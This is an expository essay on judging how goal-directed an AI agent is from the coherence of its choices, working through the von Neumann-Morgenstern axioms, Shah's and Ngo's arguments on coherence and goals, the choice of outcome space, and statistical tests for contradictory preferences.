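# Measuring how goal-directed an AI agent is from the coherence of its preferences

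## Goals, preferences and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Goal-directedness is the degree to which an agent organises its behaviour around bringing about certain outcomes. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a chess program, a robot or a language model that operates a computer. People who debate the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether such systems will pursue goals at all, and they have mostly relied on an informal notion of what pursuing a goal means.

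An observer with a record of an agent's choices may want to know whether the agent is pursuing a goal or acting almost at random. Many attempts at a formal answer start from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, because it has an exact definition of coherent preferences and a theorem for representing such preferences as numbers.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a banana is a lottery, and so is an apple for certain. An agent's preference ordering is a relation ≽ between lotteries, where A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. Similarly, A ≻ B means that it ranks A strictly higher, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them. The lottery pA + (1−p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

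In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, on such an ordering. An ordering that satisfies all four is called VNM-coherent.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a planner violates this who can neither rank "two more people learn to read" against "two more people reach the age of sixty" nor call them equally good.
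- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A car buyer violates this who ranks B above A for speed, C above B for safety, and then A above C for beauty.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some probability p at which pA + (1−p)C ~ B. An agent violates this if it regards one outcome as so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe alternative.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p above zero. To adapt an illustration that Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a person violates this who prefers an apple to a banana but would rather toss a coin for banana or chocolate than toss the same coin for apple or chocolate.

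How strong an assumption completeness is depends on what a preference is. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, and many of them doubt that a rational person must have one about every pair of options. Economists often work instead with revealed preferences, which are inferred from what an agent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that revealed preferences are automatically complete if the agent must choose something. If a test forces a program to pick one of two options, its answers therefore cannot violate completeness, but they also cannot show whether the program ranked the options equally or had no ranking of them.

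Many people say that no probability of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars, which would violate continuity. Yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, accepting a small risk of being killed. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, deliberately drop the axiom to consider agents for which an unsafe outcome is infinitely bad. By a 1954 theorem of Melvin Hausner, an ordering that satisfies the other three axioms can still be represented numerically, but each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of a single one. The agent compares lists entry by entry, moving to the next entry only when the earlier ones tie. Such an agent fails a test of VNM-coherence, although it is, if anything, more single-minded than one that passes.

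Gustafsson (2022) uses money-pump arguments to argue that an agent should satisfy each axiom. In each argument, an agent that violates the axiom accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own ranking.

### The theorem and a worked example

A utility function assigns a number u to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome:

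EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference ordering over lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value, EU, satisfies EU(A) ≥ EU(B) exactly when A ≽ B. If u is one such function, the others are exactly those of the form a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, so only the scale and zero point are arbitrary.

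A small case shows where the numbers come from. Suppose an agent ranks three outcomes A over B over C. Scale and zero point are free, so the observer can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To find u(B), the observer offers B for certain against a gamble between A and C, and raises the chance of A until the agent is indifferent. Say this happens at 60%. Then u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the observer can predict how the agent will rank lotteries that it has never seen:

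| Lottery | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.30 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.60 |
| M | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.50 + 0.12 + 0 = 0.62 |

A VNM-coherent agent with this indifference point must pick M, even though M carries the larger chance of the worst outcome. Since B is as good as a 60% chance of A and otherwise C, independence lets the observer replace B with that gamble wherever it appears. L then becomes a 60% chance of A and M becomes a 62% chance, with C as the alternative in both.

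Knowing only that the agent prefers A to B and B to C would not have been enough to rank L and M. If the agent had been indifferent at 80%, L would have had an expected utility of 0.70 and M 0.66, so the agent would have preferred L. The ranking switches when u(B) is two thirds. Rescaling the utilities does not change the ranking. Under 4u + 1, outcomes A, B and C have utilities of 5, 3.4 and 1, and L and M have expected utilities of 3.40 and 3.48, so the agent still prefers M.

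The freedom to rescale also limits what an observer can infer from the numbers. On a scale where C has utility 0 and A has utility 1, a utility of 0.6 for B means only that B is three fifths of the way from C to A. An observer cannot compare utilities across agents, so a large number is no sign of a strong desire. An agent fits the theorem's representation if it chooses as if it maximised expected utility, whether or not anything inside it computes a utility.

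When an ordering violates an axiom, no utility function fits. The best-known human case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Offered either $2,400 for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain sum. Offered a 33% chance of $2,500 or a 34% chance of $2,400, many people go for the $2,500. Subtract what the two options share in each case and the first choice implies

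0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0)

while the second implies the same line with the sign reversed. Plenty of people who answer this way see nothing irrational in it, which is one reason to be careful about treating a failed axiom as a sign that an agent has no goals.

### Policies and rewards on a small grid

A robot or a game-playing program faces a series of choices, and each action changes which choices come next. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states under each action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A reward function assigns numbers to states or transitions, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The discounted sum of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … is r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …, and an optimal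 policy maximises its expected value.

Take a robot on a grid of one row and four cells:

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exit, reward 3 | start | empty | exit, reward 4 |

In cells 2 and 3 the robot can move left or right, and entering either end cell gives the reward and ends the run. Going left from the start earns 3 immediately. Going right earns nothing on the first step and 4 on the second, which is worth 4γ. The optimal policy is to go right if γ = 0.9, which makes the right-hand exit worth 3.6, and to go left if γ = 0.5, which makes it worth 2. On a slippery floor, a move to the right might succeed only 80% of the time, and the value of a policy would be its discounted sum of rewards averaged over the possible runs.

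The theorem applies here because a policy and an environment together produce a lottery over histories, where a history is the whole sequence of what the agent observes and does. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over such lotteries. The four axioms give them a utility for each whole history, which lets them define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on everything that went before. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on the step.

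Even ordinary goals can fail this condition. Suppose the robot's goal is to enter cell 3 exactly once. The first visit must add value and the second must remove it, but a fixed reward for entering cell 3 cannot do both. So an agent can be VNM-coherent over histories without maximising any reward function of the usual kind, and a test that checks only for such functions would miss its goal.

### The intentional stance

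Calling any of these numbers a goal of the agent is a further step, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of what justifies it. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its moves. The player could work from the machine's physics or from its program, but neither was practical for the best machines, even in 1971. The player could still assume that the computer would make the most rational move, given the rules, the information it had and the goal of winning. Dennett calls this third approach the intentional stance. He notes that people also use it on animals. Someone who has never studied mice can still predict which way a mouse will go if it can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another.

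On this view, ascribing goals is justified so far as it predicts behaviour. A typical chess position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them, and an observer who assumes that the player wants to win can pick out those few in advance. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considers the objection that this view would justify ascribing goals to everything, even the lectern he is speaking from. If the lectern believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would be rational for it to stay put, which it does. Dennett replies that this ascription gives the observer no new predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and the desire was chosen to fit.

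In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it, which could suggest that goals are a matter of the observer's convenience. By 1981 he wanted to discourage that reading. He held that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact. The philosopher Robert Nozick had objected that Martians might predict human beings particle by particle, without needing to attribute beliefs or desires to them. Dennett answered that such Martians would miss a real pattern. For example, a stockbroker could phone in the same order for 500 shares using indefinitely many different finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market.

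That reply seems the most useful part of the account for measurement, since it suggests looking for a goal that stays fixed while the means change. The account is less helpful for deciding which systems count as goal-directed, because it makes goal-directedness a matter of degree and sometimes leaves its content indefinite. Dennett concedes that the stance works "at least a little bit" on a thermostat, and he thinks that when people hold contradictory beliefs or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want.

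### Coherence, goal-directedness and competence

Coherence means that an agent's choices fit a single ranking. Goal-directedness means that its behaviour is organised around outcomes. Competence is success by some standard, whether the agent's own or someone else's. Discussions of AI often conflate the three, but in simple cases an agent can have one without another.

Goal-directedness requires neither competence nor perfect coherence. A chess beginner may aim every move at checkmate and still lose every game, and a person who saves for years to buy a house may still give the answers that Allais described. Competence can also appear without a goal. If the robot's left motor burnt out, it would always roll right from cell 2 and collect the reward of 4, which is the best possible result when γ = 0.9. If the two rewards were then swapped, it would still roll right, now to the worse exit, because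 its earlier success depended on where the designer had put the larger reward.

The remaining case, coherence without goal-directedness, has caused the most argument. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that it is possible, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his reasoning as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. An agent can therefore maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The first premise holds because, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, whatever an agent has done, some utility function rates that exact history above every other.

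As with the lectern, the utility function fits perfectly because someone wrote it after watching the behaviour, so it predicts nothing about what the agent will do in a new situation. In the worked example, by contrast, one indifference point at 60% gave a definite forecast about L and M that could have turned out wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related puzzle about people, who can have consistent preferences in many ways, surely not all of which amount to choosing the means to their own true ends. Shah's argument is valid, and the *Comment* accepts it as technically sound but holds that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. The argument establishes that the mere existence of a utility function is no evidence of a goal, but it leaves open whether a more restricted kind of coherence might be evidence of one.

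### Noisy choice and arbitrary policies

The question at the start was how to tell a goal from near-random behaviour, but "random" can mean either noisy choice or an arbitrary policy. In noisy choice, chance plays a part each time, so the same question can get different answers. An agent that picks A over B 70% of the time will contradict itself in 42% of pairs of trials (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). With an arbitrary policy, somebody draws each action at random once, and the agent then follows those choices consistently.

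The robot example illustrates both. If the robot tosses a fresh coin at every step, starting from cell 2, it ends up at the left exit with probability two thirds and at the right exit with probability one third. Whenever it returns to a cell, it has an even chance of doing something different from last time. If it instead tosses one coin for cell 2 and one for cell 3 before it starts, and keeps to the results, there are four possible policies, each with probability one quarter. Two send it straight to the left exit, one sends it to the right exit, and "right in cell 2, left in cell 3" keeps it moving between the two middle cells forever.

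An observer can detect the noisy robot by repeating the question, but not the shuttling one, which gives the same answer in the same cell every time even though two coin tosses determined all of its behaviour. Shuttling is even optimal for a suitable reward function. Suppose each move between cells 2 and 3 earns a reward of 1 and the exits earn nothing. With γ = 0.9, shuttling is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while going straight to the right exit is worth 1 and going left is worth nothing.

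An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies every axiom, with the same utility for everything. It can choose in any way, including by flipping a coin, so noisy choices alone don't show that an agent violates the axioms. Before counting inconsistent answers against an agent, an observer needs some evidence that it has strict preferences, such as its willingness to give something up to get one option instead of the other.

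Arbitrary policies are the harder problem because coherence alone may not exclude them. A measure of goal-directedness needs another condition that most goals would satisfy and most arbitrary policies would not. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski suggested that the result in Alex Turner's *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* could supply a formal proxy for this distinction.

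## Choosing what the preferences are about

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies to preferences over any set of outcomes, such as three fruits, the cells where a robot might end up, or all possible histories of the universe. An investigator therefore has to choose an outcome space, the set of things the preferences are about, before measuring an agent's coherence. If the outcomes include every detail of what the agent did, every agent is coherent, so coherence is no evidence of goal-directedness.

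### A utility function for every policy

Shah gives a general recipe for this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Suppose the investigator knows an agent's whole policy. For any history h so far, the investigator knows which action the agent would take next. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and any departure from the policy yields 0, so the policy maximises U. The recipe works for any policy because it doesn't depend on what the policy is.

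One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Say that it runs for three time steps, observes nothing but its own actions, and can either twitch or keep still at each step. Its policy is to twitch after every history, so U gives 1 for each twitch and 0 for each step of keeping still:

| Run | Number of such runs | Total U |
|---|---|---|
| three twitches | 1 | 3 |
| two twitches | 3 | 2 |
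| one twitch | 3 | 1 |
| no twitches | 1 | 0 |

The robot scores 3, the highest possible total, so it counts as a perfect maximiser of expected utility. There are seven histories after which the robot has to act (one before the first step, two before the second and four before the third), so someone could choose its policy with seven coin tosses. For each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, the recipe supplies a function under which that policy scores 3, so the test cannot be used to distinguish a policy that pursues a goal from one chosen by coin tosses.

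Shah explains that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which is supposed to rule some agents out, because a deterministic record contains no choices between lotteries. Continuity and independence are conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries. If every action leads to a known history, the observer sees only that the agent chose one history over the others, and the axioms then require only a transitive ranking. The observer can always construct one by putting the chosen history at the top.

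Adding chance to the environment does not help as long as the outcomes include the agent's own actions. The twitching robot gets its 3 points whatever happens around it. Offering the agent gambles does not help either. A person who gives the answers Allais described presses one button for the first question and another for the second, and a utility function over whole histories can reward those two presses.

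The same problem arises even when U doesn't depend on the past. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives an example in which the reward is +1 if the action matches a given policy's action in the current state and −1 otherwise. Any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under the reward constructed from it in this way.

Rewards without memory miss other ordinary goals besides entering cell 3 exactly once. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that the optimal policies for any such reward are exactly those that keep to some list of permitted actions for each state. The task "always go in the same direction" doesn't fit this form. On the four-cell grid, "always left" and "always right" would both have to be optimal, so both actions would be permitted in the two middle cells. Shuttling between those cells forever would then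 be optimal too.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found similar gaps when they defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They also give efficient algorithms that an investigator can use to check in advance whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment.

### Ngo's argument against formal coherence

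The AI researcher Richard Ngo took up Shah's point in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), which disputes a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had argued that strong enough optimisation removes any incoherence that humans could predict, so highly optimised agents will appear coherent. Ngo replies that the axioms concern hypothetical preferences at a single moment, whereas Yudkowsky's claim concerns observed behaviour over time. Connecting the two requires defining the outcomes that the preferences are about. Ngo considers defining them as snapshots of the universe at an instant or as whole histories of the universe.

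Yudkowsky's example of incoherence is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are histories, the traveller may simply like going round in circles, so the trips are not incoherent. But they are incoherent if the outcomes are snapshots and the traveller could have stayed put. Suppose each city is worth a fixed amount per day. Staying in the best one is then worth at least as much per day as the circuit, and it saves the fares, so no values for the cities make the circuit optimal.

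One of Ngo's two main objections to snapshots is that they leave out some natural goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. There may be no surviving record of whether anyone read the book in an earlier year, so a single snapshot may not show whether the author succeeded. Shah suggested another example to him, a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had already played the rest.

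The other objection is that snapshots never repeat. The traveller comes home slightly older and with new memories, so the trip ends in a state that has never occurred before, and the traveller's choices are consistent. People normally ignore such details. If somebody refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, most observers would call that inconsistent, even though the person now remembers the first offer. But no theorem determines which details an observer may ignore. Ngo concludes that it is better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to use Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but stood by the overall argument.

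This seems right as a reply to Yudkowsky. The prediction that advanced agents will look coherent in any interesting sense does not follow from mathematics alone. It also requires the empirical claim that such agents care about fairly coarse features of the world. Turner reaches a similar conclusion about histories by counting preference orderings.

Formal coherence can still be useful for measurement. If an investigator announces beforehand that only the city and the money count, the traveller can fail the test. Choosing those two features takes judgement, but whether the traveller then passes is a matter of fact. Ngo's preferred notion needs the same judgement about which differences matter, and it gives other people less to check.

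The goals that snapshots leave out are harder to handle. One fix is for the investigator to add some memory to the state. For the robot that wants to enter cell 3 exactly once, the investigator can count visits and treat "one visit" as part of the final outcome. The same works for the book, since the investigator can keep a count even if nothing in the world records the events. But each addition brings the outcome space closer to whole histories. If the twitching robot's state includes what it did at each of the three steps, the state is the same as the history, and all 128 policies pass again.

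### Narrower outcome spaces

A useful outcome space must be small enough that an agent can fail the coherence test and large enough to contain the goals that agents actually have.

The investigator can define preferences over snapshots of selected features of the world. If the features are city and money, and the agent values money, the investigator can rule out paying to return to the same place. If the features include battery charge, and a robot values charge, the investigator can also rule out twitching, because the robot could have saved charge by keeping still. However, snapshots leave out any goal about the past. Returning a book to keep a promise and giving a friend a book as a present may leave the world in the same state, with the book on the friend's shelf, but an agent that cares about keeping promises has to tell the two apart. Ngo thinks that almost everyone cares about such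 things some of the time. The investigator also has to defend the list of features, and Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system would have a utility function over snapshots at all.

One reply to Ngo keeps histories as the outcomes but merges any two that no optimisation process is likely to distinguish. Two random patterns of robot twitching, for example, become the same outcome, so no utility function can favour one over the other. Keeping a promise and breaking it remain different outcomes, because people do distinguish them. But to do the merging, an investigator must already know a good deal about what agents care about, which is much of what the measurement was supposed to reveal.

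**Final states only.** *A simple toy coherence theorem* assigns value only to the state at some final time and gives every earlier step zero reward. Under that restriction, some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good. This result depends on the earlier rewards being zero, because if they could be chosen freely, any policy could be made optimal. The post answers the objection that a utility function fits any behaviour by saying that coherence concerns "utility over some specific stuff", and it mentions that Shah knew his point was misleading on its own.

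This restriction can be surprisingly weak. On the four-cell grid, all four deterministic policies pass it:

| Policy | Final cells with value 1 (the others have value 0) |
|---|---|
| always left | 1 |
| always right | 4 |
| shuttle between 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| left in cell 2, right in cell 3 | 1 and 4 |

The grid is too simple to reveal a contradiction between these policies' choices. In richer environments, restricting preferences to the final outcome does rule out some behavior, but it also excludes every goal about what happens along the way, such as keeping a promise or singing a song. The post acknowledges that an agent that fails the test may still have short-range goals. The investigator therefore has to justify both considering only the final outcome and choosing when to measure it. Someone saving for a house may have a large bank balance after five years and a house after ten,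 so the choice of date affects what they seem to want.

Turner thinks goal-directedness arises more naturally from coherence over resources, and he quotes the AI safety researcher John Wentworth in support. Wentworth's example is a real-time strategy game, in which players can build, destroy and move almost anything given enough time. Over long periods, a few resource counts matter most, because players must use resources to change anything else. An agent that wants to control anything far off will therefore care about those few numbers.

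Coherence over resources rules out waste. Suppose an agent pays $30 to save an hour on Monday and spends an hour to save $10 on Tuesday. If it had done the reverse, it would have worked the same number of hours and been $20 better off. This requirement excludes goals that forbid certain trades, such as a widow's refusal to sell her wedding ring at any price. What counts as a resource also varies. Turner notes that money is useless to someone alone in Alpha Centauri, although time to live is not. The investigator can at least appeal to facts about the environment, by showing that a few variables determine what the agent can achieve later. Wentworth himself thinks a theory should derive resources instead of assuming them.

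**Variables that the investigator chooses.** *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) discusses a method by Kenton and colleagues for finding agents in a causal model, which is a model of which variables affect which others. In some cases the method finds an agent under one plausible choice of variables and none under another. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour, also depends on the chosen variables. Behaviour that has no consistent effect on them does not count as pursuing a goal. For example, a thermostat would look aimless to someone who recorded only the humidity of the room. The investigator therefore has to explain why the chosen variables are the ones worth watching.

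**Goals with short descriptions.** Another approach restricts the utility functions instead of the outcomes. Shah remarks that a utility function which an agent represents explicitly must be relatively simple, and that simple ones seem particularly likely to lead to goal-directed behaviour. Requiring simplicity excludes most arbitrary policies. With two actions and 20 time steps, a policy chosen at random specifies an action for each of 1,048,575 histories, and usually no description of it is much shorter than the full list. But "always twitch" is a very short description, so the twitching robot still counts as goal-directed. An executor who carries out a 300-page will has a definite goal, but may not count because the goal takes so long to describe.

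The length of a rule also depends on the language used to describe it. Shah gives another example, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. In English its rule takes one line, but in a language with different names for the actions it might take a long list. Anyone who chooses a penalty for complexity therefore has to justify the choice of language too.

### Whether the result still measures the agent

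Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, made up of four commitments about where the agent ends and its environment begins, what makes the agent the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They illustrate the first with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick may or may not be part of the agent. For the third, they give an example much like Dennett's lectern, in which someone could credit a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° with the goal of setting it to 20°. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, and they hold that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

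Their argument is philosophical, and they say they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof. It also seems to treat a quantity as arbitrary because it is relative. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h, the passenger's speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both are facts about the passenger. Similarly, whether the traveller's choices are coherent over city and money is a fact about the traveller.

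The comparison with speed is imperfect because physics has a rule for converting speeds from one frame of reference to another, while nobody has a general rule for converting a coherence score over final states into a score over resources. Changing the outcome space can even reverse how two agents rank. If only money counts, a person who loses money to keep promises may look erratic, while someone who breaks them whenever it pays looks perfectly consistent. If the outcomes include whether a promise was kept, the first person may be the more consistent of the two. So it makes little sense to say one agent is more goal-directed than another without naming the outcome space.

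The dependence becomes a serious problem when an investigator picks the outcome space after seeing the behaviour. Suppose an arbitrary policy has a 5% chance of passing a coherence test in any one outcome space, and the investigator tries 20 of them. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The investigator can avoid this by fixing the outcome space in advance, or by testing the inferred preferences on choices not used to infer them.

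Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that, following Dennett, one could choose the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does. Shah's construction fails by that standard, as the lectern did, when the investigator has only a record of behaviour. After three twitches, the record fits one function of Shah's form that rewards a fourth twitch and another that rewards keeping still, so the construction doesn't predict what the system will do next.

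## Testing choices for contradictions

After deciding what the preferences are about, an investigator can collect an agent's choices and look for a set that no single ranking of the options could produce. Finding such a set is more informative than finding none, because an agent that chooses at random will sometimes avoid contradictions by luck. The investigator therefore needs to know how often a random chooser would pass the test.

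### Cycles among pairwise choices

Suppose the investigator offers every pair from a list of options, and the agent must pick one from each pair. If it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking without ties fits them. With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs and therefore 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible sets of answers. Each of the n! strict rankings produces one cycle-free set, and there are no other cycle-free sets. An agent that tosses a fair coin for each pair therefore avoids cycles with probability

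n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2)

| Options | Pairs | Sets of answers without a cycle | All sets of answers | Chance that a coin-flipper passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 64 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 1,024 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 32,768 | 2.2% |

With three options, a pass is weak evidence that an agent has a firm ranking. An agent with a firm ranking always passes, and one that chooses by coin flip passes three times in four, so a pass favours the ranking by only 4 to 3. With six options, a pass favours it by about 45 to 1. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) found that less crude random procedures, applied to three alternatives, also give transitive answers fairly often. They conclude that a small number of cycles doesn't prove that someone has fixed preferences and makes occasional mistakes.

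The figures in the table are the same for an agent that tossed its coins in advance and sticks to the results. A test with six options therefore finds contradictions in about 98% of these fixed but arbitrary policies, the same share as for agents that toss a coin at each choice. But it finds none in an agent that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, because alphabetical order is a consistent ranking.

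A pass-or-fail test is also harsh on an agent that has a ranking and slips once. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting circular triads, which are sets of three options that form a cycle. If option i wins aᵢ of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

d = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ aᵢ(aᵢ−1)/2

The fraction on the left is the number of triads, and the sum counts the triads in which one option beats both of the others. Their coefficient of consistence is 1 − d/s, where s is the largest number of circular triads that n options can produce. Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* gives limits on the number of circular triads, based on what a random chooser would achieve. At roughly the 5% level, the limit is one circular triad with six options and 13 out of a possible 30 with nine.

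Counting circular triads can exaggerate a single slip. Suppose an agent ranks six options from A down to F and answers 14 of the 15 questions accordingly, but picks F over A. A and F then form a cycle with each of the four options between them, which makes four circular triads out of a possible eight and lowers the coefficient to 0.5. If the agent had instead picked D over C, there would be no cycle, because its answers would fit a ranking with those two swapped.

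In *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, Slater (1961) complained that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified counting triads only by its simplicity and convenience. Mass (1995) describes Slater's alternative as the smallest number of answers that an investigator would have to reverse to get a ranking. That number is one for the agent that picked F over A.

This seems a fairer description of what went wrong, but the tolerance makes the test easier for any agent to pass. Of the 32,768 possible sets of answers about six options, 6,000 can be made consistent by reversing at most one answer, so the chance that an agent answering at random will pass rises from 2.2% to 18.3%. An investigator who wants to allow for slips has to compensate by using more options.

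### Gambles and independence

Pairwise choices among fixed options test only transitivity. To test independence, the investigator needs lotteries. Suppose an agent prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45, but prefers a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. If u($0) = 0, choosing the certain $30 implies

u($30) > 0.8·u($45)

and choosing the 20% chance of $45 implies

0.2·u($45) > 0.25·u($30)

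Multiplying the second line by 4 gives 0.8·u($45) > u($30), which contradicts the first. The question about small chances is the same as the question about the certain $30, except that the agent has only a 25% chance of getting to choose and otherwise gets nothing. A quarter of an 80% chance is a 20% chance. Independence requires that adding a step that affects both options equally not change the agent's preference.

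An agent can be cautious and still pass the test. An agent that maximises expected money takes the gamble on $45 both times, because its expected value is $36 against $30 in one case and $9 against $7.50 in the other. A more cautious agent might choose $30 both times, which is also coherent.

Two of the four possible pairs of answers violate independence, so a coin-flipper passes half the time. The investigator can make the test harder by repeating the question at other scales. If the agent faces the same two prizes with their chances multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/10, it must choose the same prize all four times to satisfy independence. A coin-flipper does that with probability 2/16, or 12.5%. With ten scales, the probability falls to 0.2%.

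Continuity is harder to test because no finite set of choices can violate it. An agent that turns down every gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster might still accept a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance.

### Telling a tie from a gap

Forced choices cannot violate completeness either, but the investigator can learn more by letting the agent keep what it already has. The planner who could not rank "two more people learn to read" against "two more people reach the age of sixty" might decline to swap the reading programme for the health programme, and also decline the opposite swap when holding the health programme. These refusals could mean that the planner regards the two as equally good, or that the planner has no ranking of them.

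To find out whether the planner ranks the two programmes equally or has a gap in their ranking, the investigator slightly improves the reading programme, so that it now reaches three people. If the original programmes were equally good, the improved one must be better than the health programme, and the planner should swap the health programme for it. A planner who still declines has a gap in their ranking.

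The planner might also decline because swapping is a nuisance. The investigator should therefore check that the planner will swap the two-reader programme for the three-reader one. If one extra reader outweighs the nuisance in that swap, it would also outweigh it when the planner starts with a health programme as good as the two-reader one. Repeating the check also helps to exclude a random chooser, because a coin-flipper has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of accepting the improvement ten times out of ten.

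The investigator can estimate the width of the gap by varying the size of the improvement. Suppose the planner gives up the health programme once the reading programme reaches six people, and gives up the reading programme once it reaches only one. Then the planner ranks the health programme above a reading programme for one person and below a reading programme for six, but does not rank it against the sizes in between. A gap narrower than the smallest improvement on offer would look like a tie.

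An agent with a gap in its preferences fails the test of VNM-coherence without contradicting itself. Whether it is open to a money pump is a separate question.

### Contradictions in a policy

An investigator can test a robot or a game-playing program for contradictions by treating each move as a choice among the states it could have reached next. Wentworth's theorem in *A simple toy coherence theorem* describes which policies make contradictory choices in this sense. It applies to a deterministic Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the next state. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and its action may depend on both the state and the time. Only the final state has a value.

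Every policy is trivially optimal when all final states are equally good. The policies that are optimal only then are exactly those whose contradictions connect all the final states.

The proof works backwards from the end. Just before the final step, the value of a state is the value of the best final state the agent can reach. One step earlier, it is the value of the best state the agent can reach next, and so on. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves the agent to a next state with the highest value available.

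Now suppose that the policy can move to either X or Y from two different states at the same time step, and that it moves to X from one and to Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, X must be worth at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as X, so they are worth the same. Since intermediate states have no value of their own, X has the same value as the final state that the policy reaches from it, and likewise for Y. So those two final states must have equal values.

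A contradiction between final states F and G and another between G and H together force all three to have the same value. If such links connect every final state, only the trivial values remain. Otherwise, the final states form at least two groups. The policy's choices never form a cycle among these groups, because a cycle would have merged them. The investigator can therefore order the groups from least to most preferred and assign them increasing values, for which the policy is optimal.

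Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move between two rooms, and it always moves. It goes from the kitchen to the hall and from the hall to the kitchen, though it could have stayed each time. On the last step, these choices make sense only if the two rooms are equally good. The robot that shuttled between cells 2 and 3 of the grid avoided this contradiction because it had no option to stay.

The theorem assumes that the agent receives no reward along the way, so it applies only to choices made for their later effects. The post stresses that the proof involves no trades and nobody trying to exploit the agent, which answers the objection that real agents never meet a money pump.

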